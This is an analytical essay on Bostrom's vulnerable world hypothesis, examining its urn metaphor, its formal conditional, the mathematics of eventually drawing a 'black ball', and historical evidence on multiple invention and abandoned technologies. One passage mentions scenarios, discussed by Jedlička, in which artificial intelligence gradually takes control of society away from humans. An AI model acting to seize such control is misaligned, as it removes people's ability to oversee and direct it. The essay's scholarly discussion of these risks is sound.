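# Technological determinism and the vulnerable world hypothesis: what Bostrom's argument assumes

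## Bostrom's hypothesis and the meaning of technological determinism

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that if people keep inventing things, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless by then the world has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and other writers on catastrophic risk have built on it. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes mapping possible inventions in a "tech tree" to locate the dangerous ones in advance.

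Technological determinism is an older idea than Bostrom's hypothesis and much less clearly defined. The term covers several related views, which hold that technology develops under its own momentum, shapes the society that uses it, or both. Critics have used it as an objection to Bostrom and to writers close to him. Whether the objection succeeds depends on exactly what Bostrom claimed and which of these views the critic means.

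### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and once drawn it cannot be put back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is an invention that always, or at least by default, brings down the civilization that made it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful. The nearest historical cases involve other people's inventions, such as the European ships and weapons that could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

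To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact about the history of physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, were enough.

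Szilard then has no good option. He will not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains his reasons, and explaining them spreads the secret. If he gets the American government to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some will work it out. Seizing the ingredients is no more promising, because metal is everywhere and broken glass would lie around for a very long time. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and curious people blow up many cities, and the authorities enforce a ban on the materials with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

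This is the "easy nukes" thought experiment. Real nuclear weapons were a gray ball rather than a black one because of a physical fact that nobody chose and nobody could have known before doing the research.

### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom's formal definition is a conditional, and it differs from the urn metaphor in several places. Bostrom writes that if technological development continues, people "will at some point" attain a set of capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless that civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

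That conditional contains two claims. The development claim is that the dangerous capabilities will at some point arrive if development continues. The effect claim is that, once they have arrived, they make devastation extremely likely under the semi-anarchic default condition. A person can accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone might think that cheap city-destroying weapons are bound to come but trust ordinary police work to contain them, while someone else might agree that such weapons would be ruinous but doubt that they are physically possible.

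The urn metaphor makes the development claim a little less clear. Saying that the urn contains a black ball describes what is possible, whereas the definition concerns what people will actually attain. Bostrom connects the two by remarking that, if research continues, we will eventually reach the ball and pull it out. He also uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines. A black ball might therefore be, for example, a clever financial mechanism that lets criminal enterprises grow far beyond their present size.

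The semi-anarchic default condition is his term for a world order like the present one, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
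3. Diverse motives. People and states differ in what they want, across a wide and recognizably human range. Many pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom extends the idea to individuals, because even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and that failure would matter much more if murderers had weapons of mass destruction. He also treats anarchy as a matter of degree, so a civilization can partly exit it, and how far it must go depends on the danger it faces.

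Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. He notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. The threshold is still well short of extinction. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, but sets it aside because he wants to ask whether the consequences of staying in the semi-anarchic condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A person who dislikes surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent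 the occasional destruction of a whole region, even without a threat of extinction.

He sorts the ways in which a civilization could be vulnerable into four types, each with a nickname:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, typically states, are able to cause devastation and have incentives to do it, as they would if whoever launched a nuclear attack first could expect to survive.
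- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who reasonably expect it to do good cause devastation by accident, as in a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

In Type 1, the easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be for the world to count as vulnerable. Bostrom imagines a project that takes five semi-skilled people a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count if they produced a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, because one success anywhere is enough. In the original "easy nukes" case, no single bomber could ruin civilization, but among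 billions of people there would plausibly be hundreds who would each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate.

Vulnerabilities can also end. The one in "easy nukes" would end if some later technology made it affordable to prevent the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs. If no protective technology is possible and civilization does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and its safety depends on how people organize it.

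Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also denies that it implies that civilization is doomed, although critics sometimes read the paper as a prophecy. His definition supports this denial, because it makes devastation extremely likely only if development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists, and either of those could in principle change. He thinks the hypothesis provides a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but he explicitly declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the arguments against them.

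### What "technological determinism" means

Scholars commonly define technological determinism by two components. One concerns development: technology advances by a logic of its own, in which each step makes the next one possible and the wishes of particular people or governments matter little. The other concerns effects: technology is a major cause, perhaps the main cause, of how societies change. Karl Marx gave the second component its best-known slogan in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. (Whether Marx really was a determinist is a matter of long dispute.)

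Neither component entails the other. A historian could hold that earlier pumps and metalwork made the steam engine inevitable, but that mill-owners and legislators decided how it affected workers. Another could hold that governments chose to build the atomic bomb and might well not have, but that once it existed, it changed world politics regardless of what anyone wanted.

Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), a polemic against determinism, makes the same separation with an image of a door. As Jedlička (2026) summarizes it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through. People make two choices here, first when somebody invents the technology and so opens the door, and again when somebody adopts it. Anyone who denies that the first choice is real accepts the development component, while denying the second means accepting a strong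 form of the effect component.

Few people call themselves technological determinists. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed how scholars use the phrase "technological determinism". He used Google Scholar to find the 20 highest-ranked references to it in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies affect one another. He describes the phrase as mainly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain theories and empirical claims. The sample is slanted, since many scholars in this field are known for showing how social interests shape technology, and economists or engineers might use the phrase differently. Dafoe prefers to use it for any claim that puts relatively more weight on technology's autonomy and on its power to shape society, which makes determinism a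 matter of degree.

People mostly apply the label "technological determinism" to their opponents, so it tends to stay vague because hardly anyone has to defend a precise version. Jedlička, in a recent example, calls scenarios in which artificial intelligence gradually takes control of society away from humans essentially deterministic. He distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum remains the main driver. A great many forecasts would fit the weak form, including some by people who firmly believe in political choice.

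Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, charge Bostrom himself with technological determinism. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, a body of work in which his writings are central. They argue that much of this work assumes that hazards arise from inevitable and nearly autonomous technological progress, and that it leaves out politics. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this determinism is descriptive, a belief that nobody can control technology, or prescriptive, a conviction that progress should not stop. These are very different charges, and evidence for one need not support the other.

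Bostrom says little about what he means by technological determinism. He mentions it in passing when he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he says is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism". As an example, he supposes that all technologies that can be developed will be developed. But he introduces this with "even if", so he does not commit himself to it, and he does not say which other forms he would find plausible.

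The two halves of Bostrom's hypothesis appear to match the two components of determinism. The development claim resembles the idea that technology advances by its own logic, and the effect claim resembles the idea that technology drives social change. The resemblance could be superficial, and testing it requires more exact versions of determinism. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three versions. In nomological determinism, the laws of nature and technology fix the course of society, whatever people want. In normative determinism, technology seems autonomous because a society has made efficiency and productivity its ruling norms. In unintended-consequences determinism, technology escapes control because nobody can foresee its effects. Other writers distinguish hard determinism, in which technology imposes outcomes by itself, from soft determinism, in which its effects are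 strong but depend on social conditions that could be different.

Which of these, if any, has to be true for the vulnerable world hypothesis to be true? The same question applies separately to the policy argument Bostrom builds on the hypothesis, since a case for surveillance and global governance could rest on assumptions about technology that the hypothesis doesn't need. A critic may also have found a form of determinism that neither the hypothesis nor the policy argument requires.

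## Must a dangerous technology eventually be invented?

Besides the development claim and the effect claim, Bostrom's definition has a condition (technological development continues) and an exception (civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition). Only the effect claim includes a probability, "extremely likely". The development claim uses an unqualified "will" and gives no date. If that claim is read literally, a civilization that kept inventing for a million years and missed every dangerous capability by luck would refute the hypothesis, however improbable that luck was. It is fairer to read the claim as "almost certainly will", which leaves the question of what could make it almost certain.

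The scope of the unless-clause is not obvious, but it has to cover both the claim that people will attain the dangerous capabilities and the claim about their effects. If it covered only the second, people would attain the capabilities in any case, and leaving the semi-anarchic condition would only save them from the consequences. But a world with extremely good policing might use it to stop the dangerous research. That world would go on developing technology without ever attaining the capabilities, so it would count against the hypothesis even though Bostrom's own remedy had worked. The hypothesis is therefore about a world that keeps inventing and stays semi-anarchic.

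The word "continues" in the hypothesis also needs interpreting. A civilization that gave up laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium more cheaply, but carried on with everything else would still meet the condition that technological development continues. The hypothesis therefore implies that in a semi-anarchic world such selective restraint will at some point fail.

### Containing a black ball and drawing one

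Bostrom uses the name "vulnerable world hypothesis" both for the statement that the urn contains at least one black ball and for the formal conditional. The two are not equivalent. The urn could contain a black ball that nobody ever draws. The conditional could also be true even if no single ball is black, since it concerns a set of capabilities, and several gray inventions might be ruinous only in combination.

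*How vulnerable is the world?*, a magazine version of the argument by Bostrom and van der Merwe, keeps the urn statement as the definition and leaves out the formal conditional. Someone who has read only that version could easily think the hypothesis is about what is possible.

Bostrom gives no separate argument for the premise that connects the two statements, that continued research will eventually reach a black ball. Most of the support comes from his "easy nukes" story. There he says that the general advance of science would put the discovery within reach of any inventive student, that scientists abroad would find it independently, and that a ruined civilization that had forgotten it would rediscover it after resuming nuclear physics. This is plausible for a dangerous technology close to a busy field of research, but much less clear for one far from anything people want to study.

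### The technological completion conjecture

Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) had proposed a more general premise, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He points out that the conjecture is not a tautology. It would be false if some possible capability were so difficult to obtain that no amount of effort would reach it, or if people could develop some technology but never did, even though other research continued.

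Bostrom still expects neglected capabilities to be developed if research continues, because progress in one area spills over into others. Researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In a note, he compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but the box eventually fills if you keep pouring.

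Bostrom doesn't insist on the conjecture. In the same passage he gives a milder version, in which people eventually obtain most of the important basic capabilities if development continues on a broad front, and he allows that someone might find the idea broadly right and look for exceptions. Later paraphrases are often stronger. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, extends the conjecture to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. This version drops the words "important" and "basic", which makes Bostrom sound more of a determinist than he was.

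The milder version cannot supply the missing premise, because the black balls might be among the exceptions. The full version can, if the power to wreck a civilization counts as an important basic capability, which seems reasonable. But under the conjecture, people have obtained a capability as soon as anybody has it, while a Type 1 vulnerability, the "easy nukes" kind, requires it to be cheap and easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to use. A pathogen that only three laboratories in the world could make would satisfy the conjecture without creating a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom mentions that a new black-ball technology might need experts and special equipment for several years before an average person could master it. Making it cheaply could count as a further capability that people will also obtain in time, but only if that is physically possible, and nobody has found a cheap way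 to make real nuclear weapons.

### How much has to be invented

Someone who believes that a dangerous technology is bound to arrive might hold any of three views, listed here from strongest to weakest: that inventions come in one fixed order, that people eventually invent everything possible in some order, or that they eventually invent at least one black ball.

The hypothesis doesn't require technologies to be invented in a fixed order. A fixed order wouldn't make it true, since the sequence might contain no black ball. Bostrom says that his view of technology's importance is consistent with a "re-run" of history in which the Industrial Revolution came at another time and place, or never came at all. In the 2019 paper, he calls the urn "highly tubular" because some technologies must come before others, and we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes. But this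 order is only partial. Metallurgy has to precede the jet engine, while a vaccine could come before or after the means to engineer the disease.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't require every possible technology to be invented, and inventing them all wouldn't be quite enough to make it true. Suppose a world has one potentially ruinous invention, an easily made pathogen, and one cheap vaccine that works against it. People will eventually have both, but the world goes through a period of vulnerability only if the pathogen arrives before everyone has the vaccine. Inventing everything therefore guarantees vulnerability only if some capability is ruinous whatever else people have by then. Bostrom thinks there may be such cases, in which destruction keeps its advantage even at "technological maturity", the stage at which productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

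Bostrom's argument therefore requires only the modest claim that at some time people acquire a capability that is ruinous in the circumstances of that time. This leaves a lot of room for choice about any particular invention. Suppose there are 50 possible black balls, and people have only a 10 per cent chance of ever inventing each one, independently of the others. Although they would probably avoid any given ball, the chance that they invent at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent.

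If the urn held only one black ball, the chance of drawing it would stay at 10 per cent, and nobody knows how many there are. The calculation also assumes that whether one black ball is drawn doesn't affect the chance of drawing another. If people avoided all 50 for a single reason, such as a lasting distaste for weapons research, 50 black balls might be little worse than one.

### The chance of ever drawing a black ball

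Let pᵢ be the chance that draw number i produces a black ball, given that no earlier draw did. The chance of getting through n draws safely is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so the chance of having drawn a black ball by then is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If the sum of the pᵢ grows without limit as the draws continue, the chance of eventually drawing a black ball tends to 1. This is because 1 − p is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, so the chance of avoiding a black ball is never greater than e raised to minus the sum of the pᵢ. If the sum is finite and no single draw is certain to be black, some chance of permanent safety remains.

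The three cases below all start at a chance of about 0.001 per draw.

| Chance of a black ball at draw i | After 1,000 draws | After 5,000 draws | After 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.001 | 63% | 99.3% | almost exactly 100% |
| Falls slowly, as 1/(1,000 + i) | 50% | 83% | 99% |
| Shrinks by 1 per cent per draw | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If the chance of drawing a black ball shrinks by 1 per cent with each draw, the pᵢ add up to only 0.1, and the probability of ever drawing one never passes about 10 per cent. If the chance instead falls as 1/(1,000 + i), it also approaches zero, but so slowly that the probability of having drawn a black ball approaches 100 per cent as the draws continue.

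Bostrom wrote in 2009 that if a civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, the pattern will be broken with probability one unless the chance of a break converges to zero fast enough. His 2019 remark about eventually reaching the black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, needs the same proviso but doesn't include it.

Any real civilization makes a finite number of draws, so in practice the chance of a black ball depends on the sum of the pᵢ. If each pᵢ is small, the sum must reach about 3 for a 95 per cent chance and about 4.6 for a 99 per cent chance. It does not matter what counts as one draw, because splitting a risk of 0.001 into ten risks of 0.0001 leaves the sum unchanged.

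The past provides some evidence about the size of these chances, which is reassuring about the near future but tells us little about the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that people have made 10,000 significant inventions without drawing a black ball. If the chance had been 0.0003 each time, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting this far, so a constant chance much above that is hard to believe. But a chance of 0.0003 would still mean a 95 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next 10,000 draws.

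People who expect the danger per draw to rise often point to the growing destructive power of individuals and small groups. In his 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47. This is a reason to doubt that the danger per draw has been rising, but the case against the development claim requires it to fall quickly.

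### Steering the draws

Steering research means changing the pᵢ. Nobody can do this in the original urn model, because the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. Bostrom admits that his advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones doesn't really make sense in that model, so he modifies it. In his modified version, the balls have textures that correlate with colour, which gives people clues before they draw. Strings or elastic bands connect some of the balls, so drawing one pulls out others. Many prospectors reach into the urn, hoping for gold, glory and citations.

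Suppose that people learn to read the textures and halve a constant chance of drawing a black ball, from 0.001 to 0.0005 per draw. After 1,000 draws, the probability of having drawn one is 39 per cent instead of 63 per cent. After 10,000 draws it is 99.3 per cent, which they would otherwise have reached after 5,000. A one-off improvement in foresight therefore delays a black ball, which may be very valuable, but the probability of drawing one eventually still approaches 1. To prevent that, foresight has to keep improving for as long as people go on inventing, fast enough to keep the sum of the chances across all draws finite.

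Avoiding a dangerous technology is harder when many groups could develop it. Bostrom notes that when many actors each have an independent chance of acting unilaterally, the probability that at least one does so approaches one as their number grows. If ten research groups recognize that a technology looks dangerous, but each still has a 1 per cent chance of developing it, the probability that it is developed is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 groups, the probability is above 99.99 per cent. Technologies can also be linked, so even a group that pursues only those that look beneficial may bring about a dangerous one.

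Slowing research down is different from steering it, because making the same draws later in the same order leaves the product unchanged. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach a similar result with an economic model. They distinguish transition risk, which comes from running new experiments, from state risk, which builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that only bringing experiments forward leaves cumulative risk unchanged, while permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments.

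The result changes if risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of research. For example, if doubling the number of experiments per year quadruples the yearly risk, then running the same experiments in half the time doubles the total risk. But faster development can reduce the total state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive. They study existential catastrophe, a higher bar than Bostrom's devastation, but the distinction between state risk and the risk from experiments also applies to his argument. The simple urn model leaves out state risk because all of its risk comes from drawing.

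Bostrom replies to the excuse "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" by pointing out that each scientist who works on a technology still shifts its expected arrival date a little. Even a month could matter if the technology remains dangerous until defences are ready.

### Objections to the urn

A real urn holds a limited number of balls, whereas the space of possible inventions may have no limit. If an urn holds 10,000 balls and one is black, people who never stop drawing will get it by the last draw. But if the urn were infinite and the black ball were number seven, they could draw even-numbered balls forever and never reach it. Bostrom stipulates that his box of sand is finite, but he doesn't argue that the space of capabilities is.

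Bostrom's best reply is that the completion conjecture concerns basic capabilities, not individual designs. There may be endlessly many ways to build a bomb, but perhaps only a modest number of importantly different answers to how cheaply one person can destroy a city. Even if the urn is endless, people will almost certainly draw a black ball eventually if each draw carries a constant chance of one, even a chance of 0.001. So the objection defeats the argument that people will eventually try everything, but not the argument from repeated risk, which depends on how common black balls are among the inventions people actually pursue.

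In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) observes that dangerous new weapons usually come from improved understanding that directs a search. This answers the argument that if some ruinous arrangement of matter were easy to produce, it would have occurred by accident long ago and nobody would be here. Water molecules, for example, have so many possible configurations that billions of years of accidents have sampled almost none of them, but an adversary who understood water could look in the right place. The formula still works if pᵢ is the chance that a directed search succeeds, but pᵢ then depends on what people want and know as well as on what is in the urn.

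Nielsen also questions whether a technology's danger is a fixed property, like the colour of a ball in Bostrom's urn. He calls simple, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern "recipes for ruin". He once thought that their existence depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology, but he came to think that it also depends on accidents of history. For example, whether a given molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be essentially unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd until the inhabitants had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands burning over a wide area.

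Bostrom can accept all this, since his black balls can destroy a civilization "by default" and his vulnerabilities open and close. But it is a good reason to prefer his conditional to the urn statement, because if a ball's colour depends on the circumstances of the draw, there may be no fact about whether the urn contains a black one.

A more general doubt is whether probabilities apply here at all. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the physicist David Deutsch, Walker asks whether it makes sense to quantify beliefs about scientific theories or the future. Nobody can measure pᵢ. But anyone who rejects all such probabilities has as much reason to object to the words "extremely likely" in the effect claim as to the urn. The mathematics is still useful without exact figures, because it shows that the disagreement depends on whether the danger fades and how quickly.

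### What would make the hypothesis false

Suppose the urn contains black balls, the world stays semi-anarchic, and people keep inventing forever without drawing one. The vulnerable world hypothesis would then be false, even though the statement that the urn contains black balls would be true.

Bostrom's hypothesis could be false without the world being safe in any strong sense. Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He deliberately avoids the plain negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. The case in which the chance of a black ball shrinks by 1 per cent per draw falls in the middle, because a 9.5 per cent chance of ever drawing one is far too low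 for Bostrom's "will" and far too high for "extremely unlikely".

Bostrom describes the semi-anarchic condition largely in terms of missing capacities for policing and global governance. A world could lack both and still never develop a black-ball technology, because it was too difficult, because few people wanted it, or because scientists kept to a taboo that happened to last. How often people have left a possible technology undeveloped for such reasons is a question for historians. A defender of Bostrom might say that a world able to avoid every black ball would already have left the semi-anarchic condition, but this would make the development claim true by definition, and it doesn't fit Bostrom's description of the condition.

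## Independent discovery, abandoned technologies and the order of invention

People who call an invention inevitable may mean that the laws of nature determine which technologies are possible, that inventions must come in a set order, or that the invention will arrive in a particular year whatever anyone does.

The vulnerable world hypothesis assumes that the set of possible technologies is fixed, in the sense that no policy can change whether glass, metal and a battery are enough for a nuclear explosion. Bostrom's "tubular" urn also assumes that some technologies must be invented before others. The hypothesis doesn't specify when technologies will be invented, and his policy advice assumes that people can change the timing.

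The historical evidence on the development claim seems to conflict. Independent inventors have often invented the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that particular people matter little. But governments, companies and inventors have also delayed or dropped technologies that many people at the time thought were inevitable.

### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. The website The Technium quotes some of their examples. Four observers in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611, at least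 six people invented the thermometer, and nine have a claim to the telescope.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples". He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. Geniuses still matter on this view because each does the work of many lesser scientists, but those scientists would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. If Merton is right, persuading a single scientist like Szilard to keep quiet achieves little beyond a delay.

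Merton had gone further in 1961, proposing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, were still unknown when he died, and other people made them again. But the proposal is hard to test. Once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it independently usually hear of it and stop looking, so nobody can tell whether they would have succeeded.

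A list of examples also doesn't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several attempts to measure this. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models confidentially before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins involved more than one independent discovery. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure, about 2.5 per cent per project. The rate for American patents is far lower. From 1998 to 2014 the patent office issued 1,329 decisions on who had invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of the some 6.3 million successful applications filed in that period.

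Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, reached a much higher figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970, he found that 105 had multiple efforts behind them, and in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Part of the gap arises because he counted efforts that were decades apart and included failed attempts and workable descriptions, such as a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor almost certainly could not have built. Another reason is that important problems attract more people. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have a lot of redundancy, while the details have little.

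A weapon that many governments want would presumably attract many teams, but a black ball whose importance nobody recognizes beforehand might attract very few. Clancy thinks such discoveries are the easiest to miss. Potter is less concerned, since his list includes electrical induction, whose importance people recognized only later, but he admits this is weak evidence.

Even a low rate of rediscovery can be enough for the development claim, because Bostrom's "at some point" allows a very long time. Suppose a researcher drops an idea, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. Clancy calculates that the idea would have a 67 per cent chance of still being missing after 20 years. At the same constant rate, that chance would be below 2 per cent after 200 years. If the yearly chance of publication were 0.1 per cent, the idea would still have an 82 per cent chance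 of being missing after 200 years. Clancy also warns that the rate could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other things.

Wars provide a rough test of what happens when groups of scientists work apart. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations to the enemy side's papers fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Separate communities can therefore miss each other's discoveries for decades, though this doesn't show that they would miss them forever.

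All of this evidence also concerns things that somebody did invent, since an invention nobody has made cannot appear on Ogburn and Thomas's list or on Potter's. A high rate of duplication is good evidence that removing one inventor would often have made little difference, but it doesn't show how many possible inventions everybody has missed.

### What counts as the same invention

Whether two people made the same discovery depends on how one describes it. Ogburn and Thomas credited four people with independently formulating the conservation of energy in 1847, and a fifth with anticipating them in 1842. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn counted 12 pioneers in a 1959 paper, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the number to 20. Bowler and Morus (2020) point out that the supposed co-discoverers described their findings in different ways, and that they began to use the word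 "energy" for the conserved quantity only rather late. Some doubted that energy existed in nature. Historians who describe this work broadly enough will find one discovery made many times, but they may find several if they keep to what each person wrote.

Patent lawyers have a similar dispute. Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. His critics, writing in IPWatchdog (2011), object that articles he relied on do not identify the claimed inventions, and that he did not show that the cases were both inventions and simultaneous.

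Bostrom can accept much of this objection, because his hypothesis concerns capabilities rather than particular designs. If two groups find different ways to make a pathogen that kills billions, it hardly matters whether their methods count as the same invention. *Technological Inevitability* (2008) cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who showed that the basic discoveries behind electric power could have led to several different kinds of machine, any of which might have given people electric light.

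But the details sometimes determine whether a ball is black. "The atomic bomb" describes both the real weapon and the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. Evidence that several countries would have built the real weapon is not evidence that anyone would have found the easy one, even if it had been possible. If Clancy is right that redundancy is high for important ideas and low for details, the history of multiples supports the development claim better when a broad capability is dangerous in itself than when the danger depends on an unusually easy way of getting it.

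### Heilbroner's sequence

The economist Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has passed through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has lived through the age of electricity.

He offered three pieces of evidence. Simultaneous discovery suggests that researchers work along a well-defined frontier rather than at random. Technology also makes few leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example, or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

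Heilbroner explained the sequence of inventions by two constraints, available knowledge and available skill. To build a steam engine, people have to know something about steam and be able to cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting the piston to fit. Hero of Alexandria had made a steam device in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy, and no industry of the time could turn it into a useful source of power.

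These constraints are good evidence for Bostrom's tubular urn. They explain why one invention cannot come before another, but not why the later one has to come. Heilbroner's example of interchangeable parts illustrates the difference. The system appeared in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country because governments showed little interest and there was little market stimulus. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

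Heilbroner claimed only a "roughly ordered progression" that deserved further study. He limited this claim to the technology of production, in societies that want such technology, and said that nobody could set a timetable. He called the concept of simultaneity "impressionistic". In the end, he treated technological determinism as a problem of one historical epoch.

In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign of a determinate sequence, but they are also evidence that several routes can lead to one capability. Several routes support Bostrom's argument better than a single route would, because people who want to avoid the capability have to block them all.

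### Technologies delayed, abandoned or never built

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of technology, has looked for counterexamples among technologies that were delayed, restrained or abandoned. His survey included about 160 candidates at one stage, many of which he thought needed further analysis. The table draws on the cases he describes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

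| Technology | What happened | Delay or lasting avoidance? | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle for weaving | Introduced in 1733, after some 5,000 years of weaving | Delay | None; apparently nobody saw the opportunity |
| Mechanized sawmills in England | Inventors and investors held back for centuries | Delay | A widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had banned them |
| Firearms in Japan | A ban of 250 years | Delay, in one country | The Tokugawa shogunate |
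| OGAS, an early Soviet "internet" | A Soviet committee stopped it | Delay; the internet came from elsewhere | One state's bureaucracy |
| Neural networks | Early funding and attention went to a rival approach | Delay, perhaps of decades | None; earlier choices about hardware and funding |
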